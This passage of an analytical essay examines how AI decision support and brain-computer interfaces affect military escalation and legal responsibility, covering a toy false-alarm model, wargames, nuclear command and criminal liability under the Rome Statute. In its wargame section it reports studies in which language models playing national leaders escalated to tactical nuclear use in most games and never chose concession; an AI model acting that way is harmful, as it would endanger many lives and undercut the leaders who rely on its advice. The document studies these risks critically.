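The uncertainty could also help prevent a war. A government that wanted to avoid retaliating could accept the explanation that someone had hacked the drone, even if it had doubts. But a government that had attacked on purpose could use the same excuse, and each false use would make a true explanation harder to believe. The drone's owner could make its account more credible by immediately grounding the rest of the fleet, but it would then lose the use of its drones in the middle of a crisis, which may be what the hacker wanted.

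## Whether faster decisions make escalation more likely

Speeding up a decision is dangerous if it removes the time someone would have needed to notice a mistake, but it can be harmless or even helpful if it only shortens a wait for data. No brain-computer interface is publicly known to have shortened a real military decision, so the evidence comes from AI decision-support systems, wargames and the history of nuclear false alarms.

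### From detection to action

Suppose a warship's crew detects an unidentified aircraft that will be close enough to attack the ship in 180 seconds. It may be a bomber or an airliner. The times in this table are invented, but they show how the stages of the decision might compare.

| Stage | What happens | Seconds without AI | Seconds with AI | Seconds with AI and an active BCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
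| Sensing | Radar detects the aircraft and establishes its course | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Interpretation | The crew works out what it probably is | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Deliberation | The captain looks for mistakes and weighs the options | 120 | 150 | 150.2 |
| Authorisation | A superior gives permission to fire | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Execution | The crew launches a missile | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |

The AI saves 30 seconds by combining data from several sensors and suggesting what the aircraft is. The BCI saves another fifth of a second by replacing a button press, unless the decoder's delay cancels the gain. Neither shortens authorisation, which depends on rank and rules, although a superior could eliminate that stage by giving the captain permission in advance.

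The fifth of a second that the BCI saves would matter more if a missile were two seconds away. Even the 30 seconds that the AI saves would hardly matter in a planned strike that takes hours to approve.

In the table, the captain gets all the saved time to deliberate. But the captain could instead fire 30 seconds sooner, with no more deliberation than before, or a superior could insist on an even faster response.

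### A toy model of false alarms

The value of extra checking time depends on how quickly checking uncovers mistakes. In a simple model, a captain who hasn't yet found the mistake is equally likely to find it in any given second. The chance of catching a false alarm within t seconds is then

1 − e^(−t/τ),

where e is about 2.718 and τ (tau) is the average time the captain would need to find the mistake if there were no deadline.

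If τ is 60 seconds, a captain who checks for 120 seconds misses about 14 false alarms in 100, and one who checks for 30 seconds misses about 61. The first minute of checking catches about 63 false alarms in 100, the second 23 and the third 9, so cutting the checking time by 30 seconds adds more missed false alarms than extending it by 30 seconds prevents.

Nobody has measured τ for a warship's crew, and real checking is less smooth than the model assumes. If the decisive evidence is a reply from air traffic control that arrives after 90 seconds, a captain who stops checking after 80 will miss it. Some mistakes would also survive any amount of checking. The pilots at Tarnak Farm had no information about the firing range in their cockpits, and watching the gunfire for longer would not have provided it.

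In the model, only the ratio of t to τ matters. If software cut τ to 15 seconds, for instance by displaying airline schedules and transponder signals next to the radar track, 30 seconds of checking would be as good as 120 seconds was before. A faster decision can therefore be just as careful if the captain has better evidence.

The software could also make checking slower. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls the hope that AI will give nuclear decision-makers more time an "illusion of buying time". Somebody has to verify the AI's answer, which takes longer if nobody can see how the system reached it. Suppose AI gives the captain 150 seconds instead of 120, but its opacity raises τ from 60 seconds to 90. Even with the extra time, the captain would miss 19 false alarms in 100 instead of 14.

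Fewer false alarms could make up for shorter checks, but the drop would have to be large. If a navy cut its checks from 120 seconds to 30, its sensors would have to produce 78% fewer false alarms to keep the number of mistaken attacks the same.

### Who gets the saved time

The same AI can make mistaken attacks rarer or more common, depending on what the captain's superiors and the opponent do. These examples keep τ at 60 seconds:

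| Situation | Seconds until the deadline | Seconds for other stages | Seconds for checking | False alarms missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 180 | 60 | 120 | 14 |
| AI, and the captain uses the saved time to check | 180 | 30 | 150 | 8 |
| AI, and superiors demand a shot within a minute | 60 | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| No AI, and the opponent can attack a minute sooner | 120 | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| AI, and the opponent can attack a minute sooner | 120 | 30 | 90 | 22 |

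If the captain can use the time the AI saves for checking, the AI is worth having whatever the opponent does. It cuts missed false alarms from 14 to 8 against a slow opponent and from 37 to 22 against a fast one. But if both navies buy AI and also use it to attack a minute sooner, each misses 22 false alarms, up from 14 before either had AI, even though each made a sensible choice.

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure inherent in a situation, such as the flight time of a missile, from time pressure that an organisation induces. Their example of induced pressure is the Israeli military's alleged use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza, which +972 Magazine and Local Call reported. Anonymous sources told the reporters that the system had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced. One source reported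 spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

In that account, the superiors caused the hurry by demanding more targets, and they could have relaxed that demand, whereas a captain facing a real missile cannot relax the time pressure.

A fast opponent can also change decisions far above the captain's level. Horowitz (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a state afraid of quickly losing a conventional war might adopt riskier nuclear procedures. It might prepare to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land, or authorise lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Advance authorisation removes the one stage in the warship example that neither AI nor a BCI could shorten.

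Horowitz expects this temptation to be weaker in states confident that they could retaliate after being attacked. If so, submarines that the enemy can't find may do more than any interface to give leaders time to think.

### Evidence from wargames

In a wargame for RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers concluded that the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation.

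Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. Instead, the fighting in the game escalated until people died, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". This suggests one way a fast exchange between machines could become a crisis for political leaders. But the game was exploratory, and RAND reports no slower version for comparison, so it can't show how much of the escalation was due to speed.

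The players also gave their systems different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. War on the Rocks explains the appeal of this by quoting *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the doomsday machine is credible because no human can interfere with it. A player who gives up control to look determined also gives up the chance to correct a mistake, so the lack of time to check decisions is part of the threat.

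Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a more controlled experiment with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in an imagined confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. They first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether they told each team that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew had much or little training. In the second move, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams chose a response.

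China's reaction to the deaths had a detectable effect on the experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. Each of the four combinations of accuracy and training had about 12 of the 48 teams, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a warning about human-machine teaming, because an accurate description of a weapon's weaknesses won't make people safer if they write the same rules for a good weapon and a bad one.

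Lamparth and colleagues then had language models simulate teams of experts in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, but the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the human teams on only 10 and 9 actions, respectively. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose to use the AI weapon for automated targeting more often than people did, but all three models also recommended holding fire unless fired upon more often than people did. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their decisions.

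These models are now several generations old. Because the people and models played separately, the experiment shows that a model can be a poor substitute for a human adviser, but not what happens when an expert with two minutes to decide reads a model's advice.

The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

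Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 escalate much further. Payne scored actions on a scale where 125 meant nuclear signalling, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in games without an explicit deadline and 900 in games with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one.

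Payne counted these deadlines in turns, not seconds, so the models didn't have less time to think. They could, however, take into account that the game would soon end and that the loser would have no chance to recover. Players in such a game also have less reason than a real leader to fear what happens after the last turn. The games with deadlines had different storylines too, so, as Payne acknowledges, the effect of the deadline can't be isolated. The results are good evidence that a model can seem restrained in one setting and aggressive in another, but weak evidence about how people act when they have to hurry.

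Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and only that player knew it was unintended. These happened occasionally. The opponent saw the action but not the explanation, much as a government would after a decoder error or a forged command. Three players reached all-out nuclear war. One of them, Gemini, chose it. The other two, both GPT-5.2, had chosen actions so close to it that an accident was enough to take them there.

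*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes earlier simulations with similar results. In one, all five models tested escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict.

The strongest experimental evidence on the sceptical side comes from *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. In 2023, CSIS asked 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience to respond to a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. They were randomly divided into two groups, only one of which knew how advanced the rival's AI was. In the first round, the groups' choices of diplomatic, economic, informational and military measures did not differ significantly.

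With so few players, that finding rules out only very large differences. If 9 of 15 people in one group (60%) and 13 of 14 in the other (93%) had chosen a measure, the difference would still not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers also scripted the rival's moves, so the game could not show a spiral in which each side reacts to the other. They varied what the players knew about the rival's AI but did not vary how much time the players had.

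In the discussions, players who knew about the rival's AI worried that its automated warning system might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack. Those who didn't know wanted more diplomatic contact to clear up the uncertainty. In both groups, experienced players responded to AI by trying to contact people on the other side, which takes time.

None of these studies gave the same people the same false alarm with different amounts of time. A direct test would give some teams 30 seconds and others 120, with and without AI advice, and include some real attacks among the false alarms. The researchers could count failures to respond to a real attack as well as mistaken shots, since a team that never fired would make no mistaken shots but miss every real attack.

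### Where an interface could enter nuclear decisions

Nobody is publicly known to use a BCI in nuclear command, and HSToday describes the risks of doing so as "still notional". According to IFSH, Favaro and Schwarz consider three places where human augmentation could matter: the chain of advice and decision, the chain that carries out an order, and the phase before a decision.

Officers judge whether a warning is real, advisers present options and a leader chooses. Afina suggests that an AI-connected interface could help people verify information in time and complement their gut feelings, which are risky to rely on alone. But if the warning officer, the adviser and the leader all received the same AI assessment through their interfaces, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right than agreement between three independent judgements.

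The time available to respond to an attack is short, but much longer than the time a brain-computer interface (BCI) could save. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic glide weapons could cut it to less than ten minutes, because they steer around sensors and get closer before anyone detects them.

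Suppose a leader has 20 minutes, and detecting the attack, gathering the advisers and sending the order take six. That leaves 14 minutes to deliberate. If a glide weapon reduces the total to eight minutes, only two are left. AI that halved the six minutes would raise the time for deliberation from two minutes to five, but this would restore only a quarter of the 12 minutes lost. A BCI that saved even two seconds would make almost no difference.

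Crews carry out a launch order by authenticating it and launching the missiles. If they have to launch before the enemy's missiles arrive, each second they save could give the leader another second to think before deciding. But faster execution would also leave the crew less time to notice that something was wrong with the order, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Further automation may not save much time either, since Horowitz notes that the American system already automates the delivery of a launch order once a person has activated it.

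The phase before a decision covers work done before a crisis, such as selecting and training the people involved. The Deccan Herald reports that the neuroscientist Moran Cerf has suggested scanning presidents' brains to learn how they make decisions. A scan might show that one president thinks better in the morning or after a meal. There would be plenty of time to check such findings, but they would be of little use if a warning came at night, and they would be very valuable to an enemy.

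Cerf also has a simpler proposal that requires no neurotechnology, which is for the president to let subordinates speak first in a crisis meeting, because they are less likely to disagree once the president has spoken. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) calls bias a critical but neglected factor in these decisions. Changing the speaking order would address part of that problem without taking more time or adding a system that could be hacked.

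### What Petrov knew

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" flashed on a screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty, watching for American missiles. The early-warning system indicated an attack, but he correctly reported to his superiors that it had malfunctioned.

Petrov later explained that he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than the five missiles the system reported. This knowledge of nuclear strategy, which the system did not use, gave him a quick way to test the warning. In the toy model, that lowered τ, whereas faster reporting would not have helped him.

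Horowitz takes the case as a warning that an officer who had learned to trust AI software might never question it. He separately argues that software that recognised a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. That time would be more useful if the display showed why the software had raised the alarm. An officer who saw only "attack, 97% certain" might not find out that the system had detected just five missiles.

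There are no recordings of a large nuclear attack to train such software on, so developers would have to rely heavily on simulations, and experience can't fully establish how reliable the software is. In *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), Andrew Fishberg argues that decision-makers in nuclear command need assurances about worst-case performance, not just good average performance. Every warning of a nuclear attack since 1945 has been false, so officers have good reason to doubt the next one even if it comes from an excellent detector.

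Petrov's decision may have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, but he couldn't launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and decide to retaliate.

### Promises to keep humans in control

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers adds that section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

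Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, considers the principle of keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold one another to account. Their promises require a person to take part but set no minimum time for that person to think. A leader who approves an AI's recommendation after ten seconds is therefore still in the loop, even if the approval comes through a brain-computer interface.

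In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts meeting in Rome urged governments to prevent reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball proposes a formal, ideally binding commitment to human control, along with regular reports and independent audits. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

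His proposal to move away from prompt retaliation would add the most time for deliberation. A government that did not plan to launch before incoming missiles landed could wait for proof that the attack was real, which would extend t from minutes to hours in the toy model. But the government would need to be confident that enough of its weapons and leaders would survive.

Russia may find it harder to have that confidence. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US officials discuss why Russia has more use for an automated nuclear chain of command than the United States does. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and transmit the order. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

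A system like Perimeter could reduce the pressure to launch early and give leaders more time to decide, since they would know that retaliation did not depend on their survival. But if a false detection coincided with a broken communications link, retaliation could go ahead without their involvement.

The separation between nuclear command and other military AI may not last. Fujimoto and Benz point out that integrating nuclear command is one of the five lines of effort in the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its command systems. An AI tool that met the standard for conventional targeting could then inform a nuclear decision, although nobody had approved it for that purpose.

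### How much seconds matter to leaders

AI Frontiers argues that political leaders will never hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to do so. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* likewise considers AI more likely to advise leaders on nuclear weapons than to decide for them. These are good reasons to doubt that a computer will start a nuclear war by itself, but they do less to address worries about speed, since leaders who make the decision themselves can still make it too fast. AI Frontiers itself lists machine speed among the ways AI makes war more likely.

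The sceptics are more convincing when they point out that a few seconds at the tactical level rarely determine how long leaders have to decide. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to AI Frontiers, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the frantic early days and later dropped them. That took days, so an interface that saved a fifth of a second would have made no difference. Even in the warship example, using the fifth of a second saved by the BCI for checking would reduce missed false alarms only from 13.53 to 13.49 per 100.

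Better information can also calm a crisis. Trinkunas and Lin (*Introduction*, 2026) note that satellites can give governments more time to understand events, and that AI can help them pick out important signals. They add that the use of emerging technologies in Ukraine has not so far led to nuclear escalation. But this is one war, and the Biden administration seriously feared in late 2022 that Russia would use a nuclear weapon. Trinkunas and Lin report that the contributors to their collection are pessimistic about the short to medium term.

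Information is most calming when it shows that the other side is not preparing to attack. But the sensors that provide this information could also reveal where a rival hides its mobile missiles. The rival might then fear losing them and feel pressure to use them first, even if the information was accurate. Horowitz doubts that this danger is imminent, because an attacker would have to track and hit many moving launchers at nearly the same time.

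Faster tactical decisions could still affect leaders by giving them more incidents to deal with. War on the Rocks compares automated command with automated trading, which contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when hundreds of billions of dollars in market value briefly vanished. Exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades afterwards, but a government can't undo the deaths caused by a mistaken attack.

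Suppose faster weapons raise the number of mistaken attacks between two rivals from two a year to six, and leaders have plenty of time to think in each case but still let one in 20 grow into wider fighting. Wider fighting would then break out three times a decade instead of once. To keep the risk at its old level, leaders would have to let only one attack in 60 escalate.

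## Who is responsible for an unlawful attack

A drone can kill a civilian without anyone having committed a crime. Guilt under international criminal law depends on both what a person did and what they knew or intended. If a weapon fires on its operator's half-formed reaction, the operator may have caused the attack without the required knowledge or intent. No court is publicly known to have tried a case about a brain-controlled weapon, so legal writing on brain-computer interfaces relies on hypothetical cases. AI-assisted targeting without neurotechnology has already led to a dispute over a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

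### Act, intent and command

A prosecutor normally has to prove that the accused acted voluntarily, or failed to act when the law required it (the *actus reus*), and had a guilty mind at the time (the *mens rea*). Someone who knocks a loaded rifle off a table during a seizure and kills a bystander meets neither condition.

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), people are criminally responsible only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule applies. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's judges interpreted that phrase as requiring virtual certainty. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough under Article 30.

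Other courts have been less demanding than the ICC. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. The ICC had not yet settled the point when White (2008) examined brain-controlled weapons in *Brave New World*. He noted that the Red Cross had found recklessness sufficient in both Anglo-American and civil-law countries. The ICC's later, stricter reading widens the gap in responsibility that worried him.

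Under the command responsibility rule in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are guilty of crimes by troops under their effective control if they knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the troops were committing or about to commit them, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Proving that a commander should have known is easier than proving intent. But Article 28 applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime.

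### A shot that nobody decided to fire

Suppose a soldier watches images from an armed drone while wearing a reactive BCI, which triggers the drone's weapon when its decoder detects the brain's response to a target. A farmer lifts a shovel. The soldier's brain reacts as it would to a rifle, the decoder registers the reaction as an order to fire, and the drone kills the farmer. With one more second, the soldier would have recognised the shovel and held fire.

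In tests, the system had fired without the soldier's endorsement on one mission in 100. The developer reported this and recommended a physical confirmation switch. The commander read the report but disabled the switch because it slowed the drones. The soldier knew only that the army had approved the system.

| | On these facts | Facts that would make the case stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | Used an approved system and never decided to fire | Had seen it fire this way before and kept using it |
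| Commander | Knew the error rate and removed the safeguard | Was virtually certain that civilians would die, or ignored earlier crimes by the crew |
| Developer | Reported the fault and proposed a remedy | Hid the test results, or knew that the army meant to attack civilians |
| State | Its forces killed a civilian with a system they knew to be unreliable | Had received reports of similar deaths and changed nothing |

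### The soldier

White argues that a weapon controlled through a brain-computer interface (BCI) challenges the requirement of a voluntary act. Lawyers have given two reasons for that requirement: courts could not prove what a person was thinking, so they needed something visible, and it is unfair to punish people for bad thoughts they never carry out. Courts did not have to choose between these reasons while thoughts left no record, but the record a BCI leaves weakens the first and forces a court to decide how far the second justifies the requirement. The Rome Statute offers little help because its drafters could not agree on a definition of the criminal act and left it out.

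Fairness seems enough to settle most cases. The man with ALS who works through his implant is acting when he sends an email, even though he touches no keyboard. If he launched a missile with an active BCI, few judges would accept that he had only had a thought, because he chose to send the command and could have chosen not to. The soldier in the example made no such choice, since the reaction to the shovel was more like a startle than an act.

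White also draws on the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who found that brain activity starts about 550 milliseconds before a spontaneous movement, while people become aware of deciding to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet thought they could still veto the movement after becoming aware of the decision. A weapon that responded to the early activity would fire before the person could veto it. The later stop-light experiments support White's point, which does not depend on what Libet's timings mean for free will, a question philosophers dispute.

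White's other evidence is weaker. He cites an experiment in which a computer correctly predicted people's choices 71% of the time. The participants had only two options, adding or subtracting, so guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers also used a brain scanner that a soldier could not carry.

A prosecutor could also argue that the soldier acted voluntarily earlier, when switching on the BCI. In 1956 New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a driver who had killed four children during an epileptic seizure, because he had chosen to drive knowing that he was prone to seizures. Switching on the BCI was just as voluntary. This argument answers White's objection about the act, but the prosecutor would still have to prove a guilty mind. The driver was charged with criminal negligence, whereas the ICC's crime of directing an attack against civilians requires intent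 to attack them.

On the facts given, the soldier had no such intention and little reason to distrust the system. If the soldier had seen the drone fire twice on mere reactions and had left the BCI on, a national court could consider a manslaughter charge, and a tribunal that accepted recklessness could consider a war crime charge. Article 30 would probably still prevent a conviction at the ICC.

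### The commander

If the soldier committed no crime, the officer who disabled the switch cannot be charged under Article 28, because there was no subordinate's crime for the officer to prevent or punish.

The prosecutor would have to rely on the commander's own conduct. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers a person who commits a crime through somebody else, even if that other person is innocent. A commander who deliberately exploited the soldier's reflexes to kill farmers would be guilty, but one who only wanted faster drones would not be guilty unless they were virtually certain that farmers would be killed.

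A large fleet complicates that test. If each mission has a 1% chance of an unintended shot, the chance of at least one in 500 missions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The commander of the fleet can therefore be almost sure that an unintended shot will occur, even though a soldier on any single mission can reasonably expect none. But a court would probably not treat knowledge of an overall error rate as an intention to attack civilians, just as air force commanders are not war criminals merely because they know that some of their bombs will miss.

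White would close the gap by extending command responsibility to people who approve weapons that create an unreasonable risk of war crimes. Otherwise, he warns, states would have a reason to develop weapons that could cause war crimes for which nobody could be punished. The incentive is real, but command responsibility is an awkward remedy because it concerns supervising people. A separate offence of recklessly fielding a dangerous weapon would fit the conduct better. States would have to create it before the attack, since international law forbids convicting people of crimes that did not exist when they acted.

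### When monitoring tells the commander

UNIDIR has pointed out that monitoring soldiers' brains may increase their commanders' liability. Without monitoring, a prosecutor has to show that a commander noticed an operator's exhaustion or should have noticed it. A passive BCI may give the prosecutor a record showing when a warning appeared on the commander's screen and that the commander closed it.

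The record's importance depends on the charge. Article 28 requires that a commander knew or should have known of crimes, and a warning that an operator is overloaded does not indicate a crime. The record could matter much more in a disciplinary case for neglect of duty, or in a claim that the state failed to take precautions.

Warnings from an unreliable monitor also do little to put a commander on notice of overload. In the earlier example of a six-hour watch, about seven in ten overload warnings were false, so a commander would have a reasonable defence for ignoring one.

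Commanders might respond to the added liability by refusing to collect the data, which would protect them but leave tired operators and the people they aim at in more danger. An army could reduce that temptation by deciding in advance which readings require a commander to replace an operator. A commander who followed the rule would then have a record to support their defence.

White suggests that when an interface shows that a pilot is highly stressed, letting a computer make the final targeting decision might reduce indiscriminate attacks. If the computer chose wrongly, investigators would have to look at whoever wrote the rule and approved the software.

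### The developer and the state

In 1946 a British military court convicted the owner of a firm that supplied Zyklon B gas to Nazi camps, along with his deputy, because they knew that the camps were using it to kill people. The court acquitted the firm's technician. White treats the case as a precedent for prosecuting weapons developers, but a company that reports a 1% error rate and recommends a switch is in a very different position from men who knew about mass murder. The Rome Statute also generally requires that a person who assists a crime do so for the purpose of facilitating it.

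If the developer hid the test results, fraud charges and civil claims would be more realistic than a war-crimes trial. Under a 1988 US Supreme Court decision, contractors that build equipment to precise government specifications have a defence against many claims over its design, provided they warned the government of dangers they knew about and it did not. This gives them a reason to disclose risks. White hopes that the threat of prosecution would make engineers design more accurate weapons, but it could also make them test less and keep fewer records.

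Governments may not want to prosecute engineers who are useful to them. White notes that after the Second World War the United States shielded Shiro Ishii, a central figure in Japan's biological warfare programme, from prosecution.

A claim against the state avoids many of these difficulties. Additional Protocol I makes its parties responsible for everything their armed forces do, so the farmer's family would not have to identify a guilty individual. The death alone would not prove a violation, because IHL allows for honest mistakes by forces that took feasible precautions, but in this case the army had turned off a safeguard.

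Koecke argues that a reactive BCI can never distinguish targets better than the same soldier deciding consciously, so letting the soldier decide is a feasible precaution. An army cannot use the speed of battle as an excuse if its own choice of weapon created that speed. This reasoning is persuasive when the soldier has time to decide, but less so against an incoming missile, when conscious judgement may come too late to protect anyone.

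Compensation can take years. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States took until 1996 to agree to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, and it did not admit legal responsibility. The settlement came too late to calm the crisis in which the attack took place.

### Thinking spread across people and machines

Noll (2014), in *Weaponising neurotechnology*, raises the more fundamental objection that IHL presupposes thought that takes place in one human being and is tied to language, whereas a neuroweapon spreads thought across people and machines and largely does without words. He argues that this makes the distinction between superior and subordinate unstable, which undermines the premises of responsibility. Noll concludes that nobody can assess whether future uses of such weapons would be lawful. States could apply IHL to them only by reviewing decisions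 so thoroughly that the gain in speed would be lost.

He expects sellers to promote neuroweapons as more accurate and more lawful than ordinary weapons. *Neuroweapons place in a future war*, a Lund University article about his work, describes a situation that makes this promise attractive, in which a soldier in a tank in a crowded city has to tell hostile fighters from civilians under extreme stress.

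Noll's claim about shared thinking is too broad because it would also apply to strikes made through Maven. Analysts, lawyers, commanders and software already contribute to a single Maven strike, and a court can still ask what each person knew and did. In response to Noll's claim about language, Koecke argues that soldiers under fire do not debate the law in words either, and that proportionality leaves room for common sense and good faith.

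Language matters to command because a soldier can question a spoken order, refuse it, and repeat it later in court. If software nudged a soldier's brain towards a target, nobody would have given such an order, and the soldier might not know where the impulse came from. The software could not stand trial as a superior. No existing interface can steer a soldier in this way with any precision, so the problem would arise only with a possible future weapon.

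Noll's argument about speed applies to the drone in the example. Koecke disagrees with him about language but also rejects the reactive BCI, because the soldier cannot veto a shot. Adding a veto would restore control but use up the time the weapon was supposed to save.

### Existing law or new rules

Other lawyers start from existing rules. *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents Valentin Jeutner's argument that international law already covers autonomous weapons comprehensively. *The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare* (Boothby, 2026) evaluates how existing principles apply to BCIs, including thought-controlled weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Emerging Technologies* page lists a post on liability for firing through a BCI, part of its series on the book. Under existing law, an inquiry into the farmer's death would focus less on the soldier's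 reflex than on the decision to deploy an unreliable system without its switch.

In the article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), Mitt Regan traces responsibility through a weapon's whole life, from research and procurement to testing, training and use. He attributes the Vincennes disaster to the interaction between the crew and an interface with known, uncorrected flaws. Tracing responsibility this way is a good way to prevent the next accident, but it is less useful to a criminal court, which has to convict individuals. If 40 people each make a small decision that seems reasonable, perhaps none of them has the knowledge that Article 30 requires.

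Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, see "profound gaps" in the law. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports that autonomous weapons in Ukraine killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and at least two combatants near Bakhmut two years earlier. He argues that law designed for human decisions does not fit opaque machines that adapt in real time, and he wants rules that reach beyond individual human intent.

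His example from Bakhmut is partly a counterexample. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said the people who launched the swarm there knew it would kill everything in the area they had chosen. Anyone who launched such a swarm into an area they knew contained civilians would have the knowledge that Article 30 requires. The gap arises when users sincerely expect a weapon to spare civilians and it sometimes fails to.

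Existing law is adequate for many claims against states and for prosecuting people who knew that an attack would unlawfully kill civilians. It is weakest when an officer knowingly took a serious risk of such deaths, national prosecutors will not act, and the International Criminal Court is the only court left. New rules would help most in those cases, especially if they made recklessness punishable.

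### The school in Minab

A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, according to Newsweek. American forces were using Palantir's Maven system in that war. There is no public evidence that neurotechnology played any part.

The alleged causes of the strike remain unproven. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran in Maven at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

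Each alleged cause would implicate different people. If the intelligence was out of date, the analysts and the commander may honestly have believed that the building was a military target. They would not then have intended to attack civilians, but they might still have failed to check the target adequately. Over-reliance on AI would raise questions about training and how much time superiors allowed for each target, but it is not a crime in itself.

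The allegation that warnings were ignored is the most serious for individuals. Investigators would need to know who received a warning, whether it identified the building as a school, and whether the recipient could still have stopped the strike. An officer who approved the attack after reading such a warning would be in a very different position from one whose staff never passed it on.

The companies' statements do little to settle who is responsible. Software can work as designed and still pass on an outdated database entry, and a human can make the final decision without seeing anything that would reveal the mistake. Both companies also have an interest in placing responsibility with the military. If Anthropic cannot see how the armed forces use its model, it is harder to prove that the company had the knowledge required for criminal liability, but it is also harder for the company to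 find and correct a fault.

The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute, so a prosecution would most likely depend on American military or civilian law, and therefore on the government whose forces were under investigation. That government could pay compensation without convicting anyone.

### What a log can prove

Anyone investigating a strike prepared with Maven would want the target file, including the date of each image, the name of the person who marked the building, the software's recommendation and the time the approver spent on it. If the strike involved a BCI, they would also need the raw brain signals, the decoder's output, an exact copy of the decoder as it was that day, and a record of any attempt to cancel.

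The order of events could clear a soldier. Suppose the drone launched a missile, the soldier pressed the abort button 0.4 seconds later, and the missile struck two seconds after that. The farmer was still alive when the soldier pressed the button, so the soldier could not have been reacting to his death. The record would be strong evidence that the soldier had not wanted the shot, but not proof, since people can change their minds quickly.

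The decoder's own entry would be much weaker evidence of intent. The legal scholar Stephen Morse doubted that courts would ever have brain data from the moment of a crime, and White replied that brain-controlled weapons would probably provide it. White is right about the data, but an entry marked "fire" records only what the decoder inferred.

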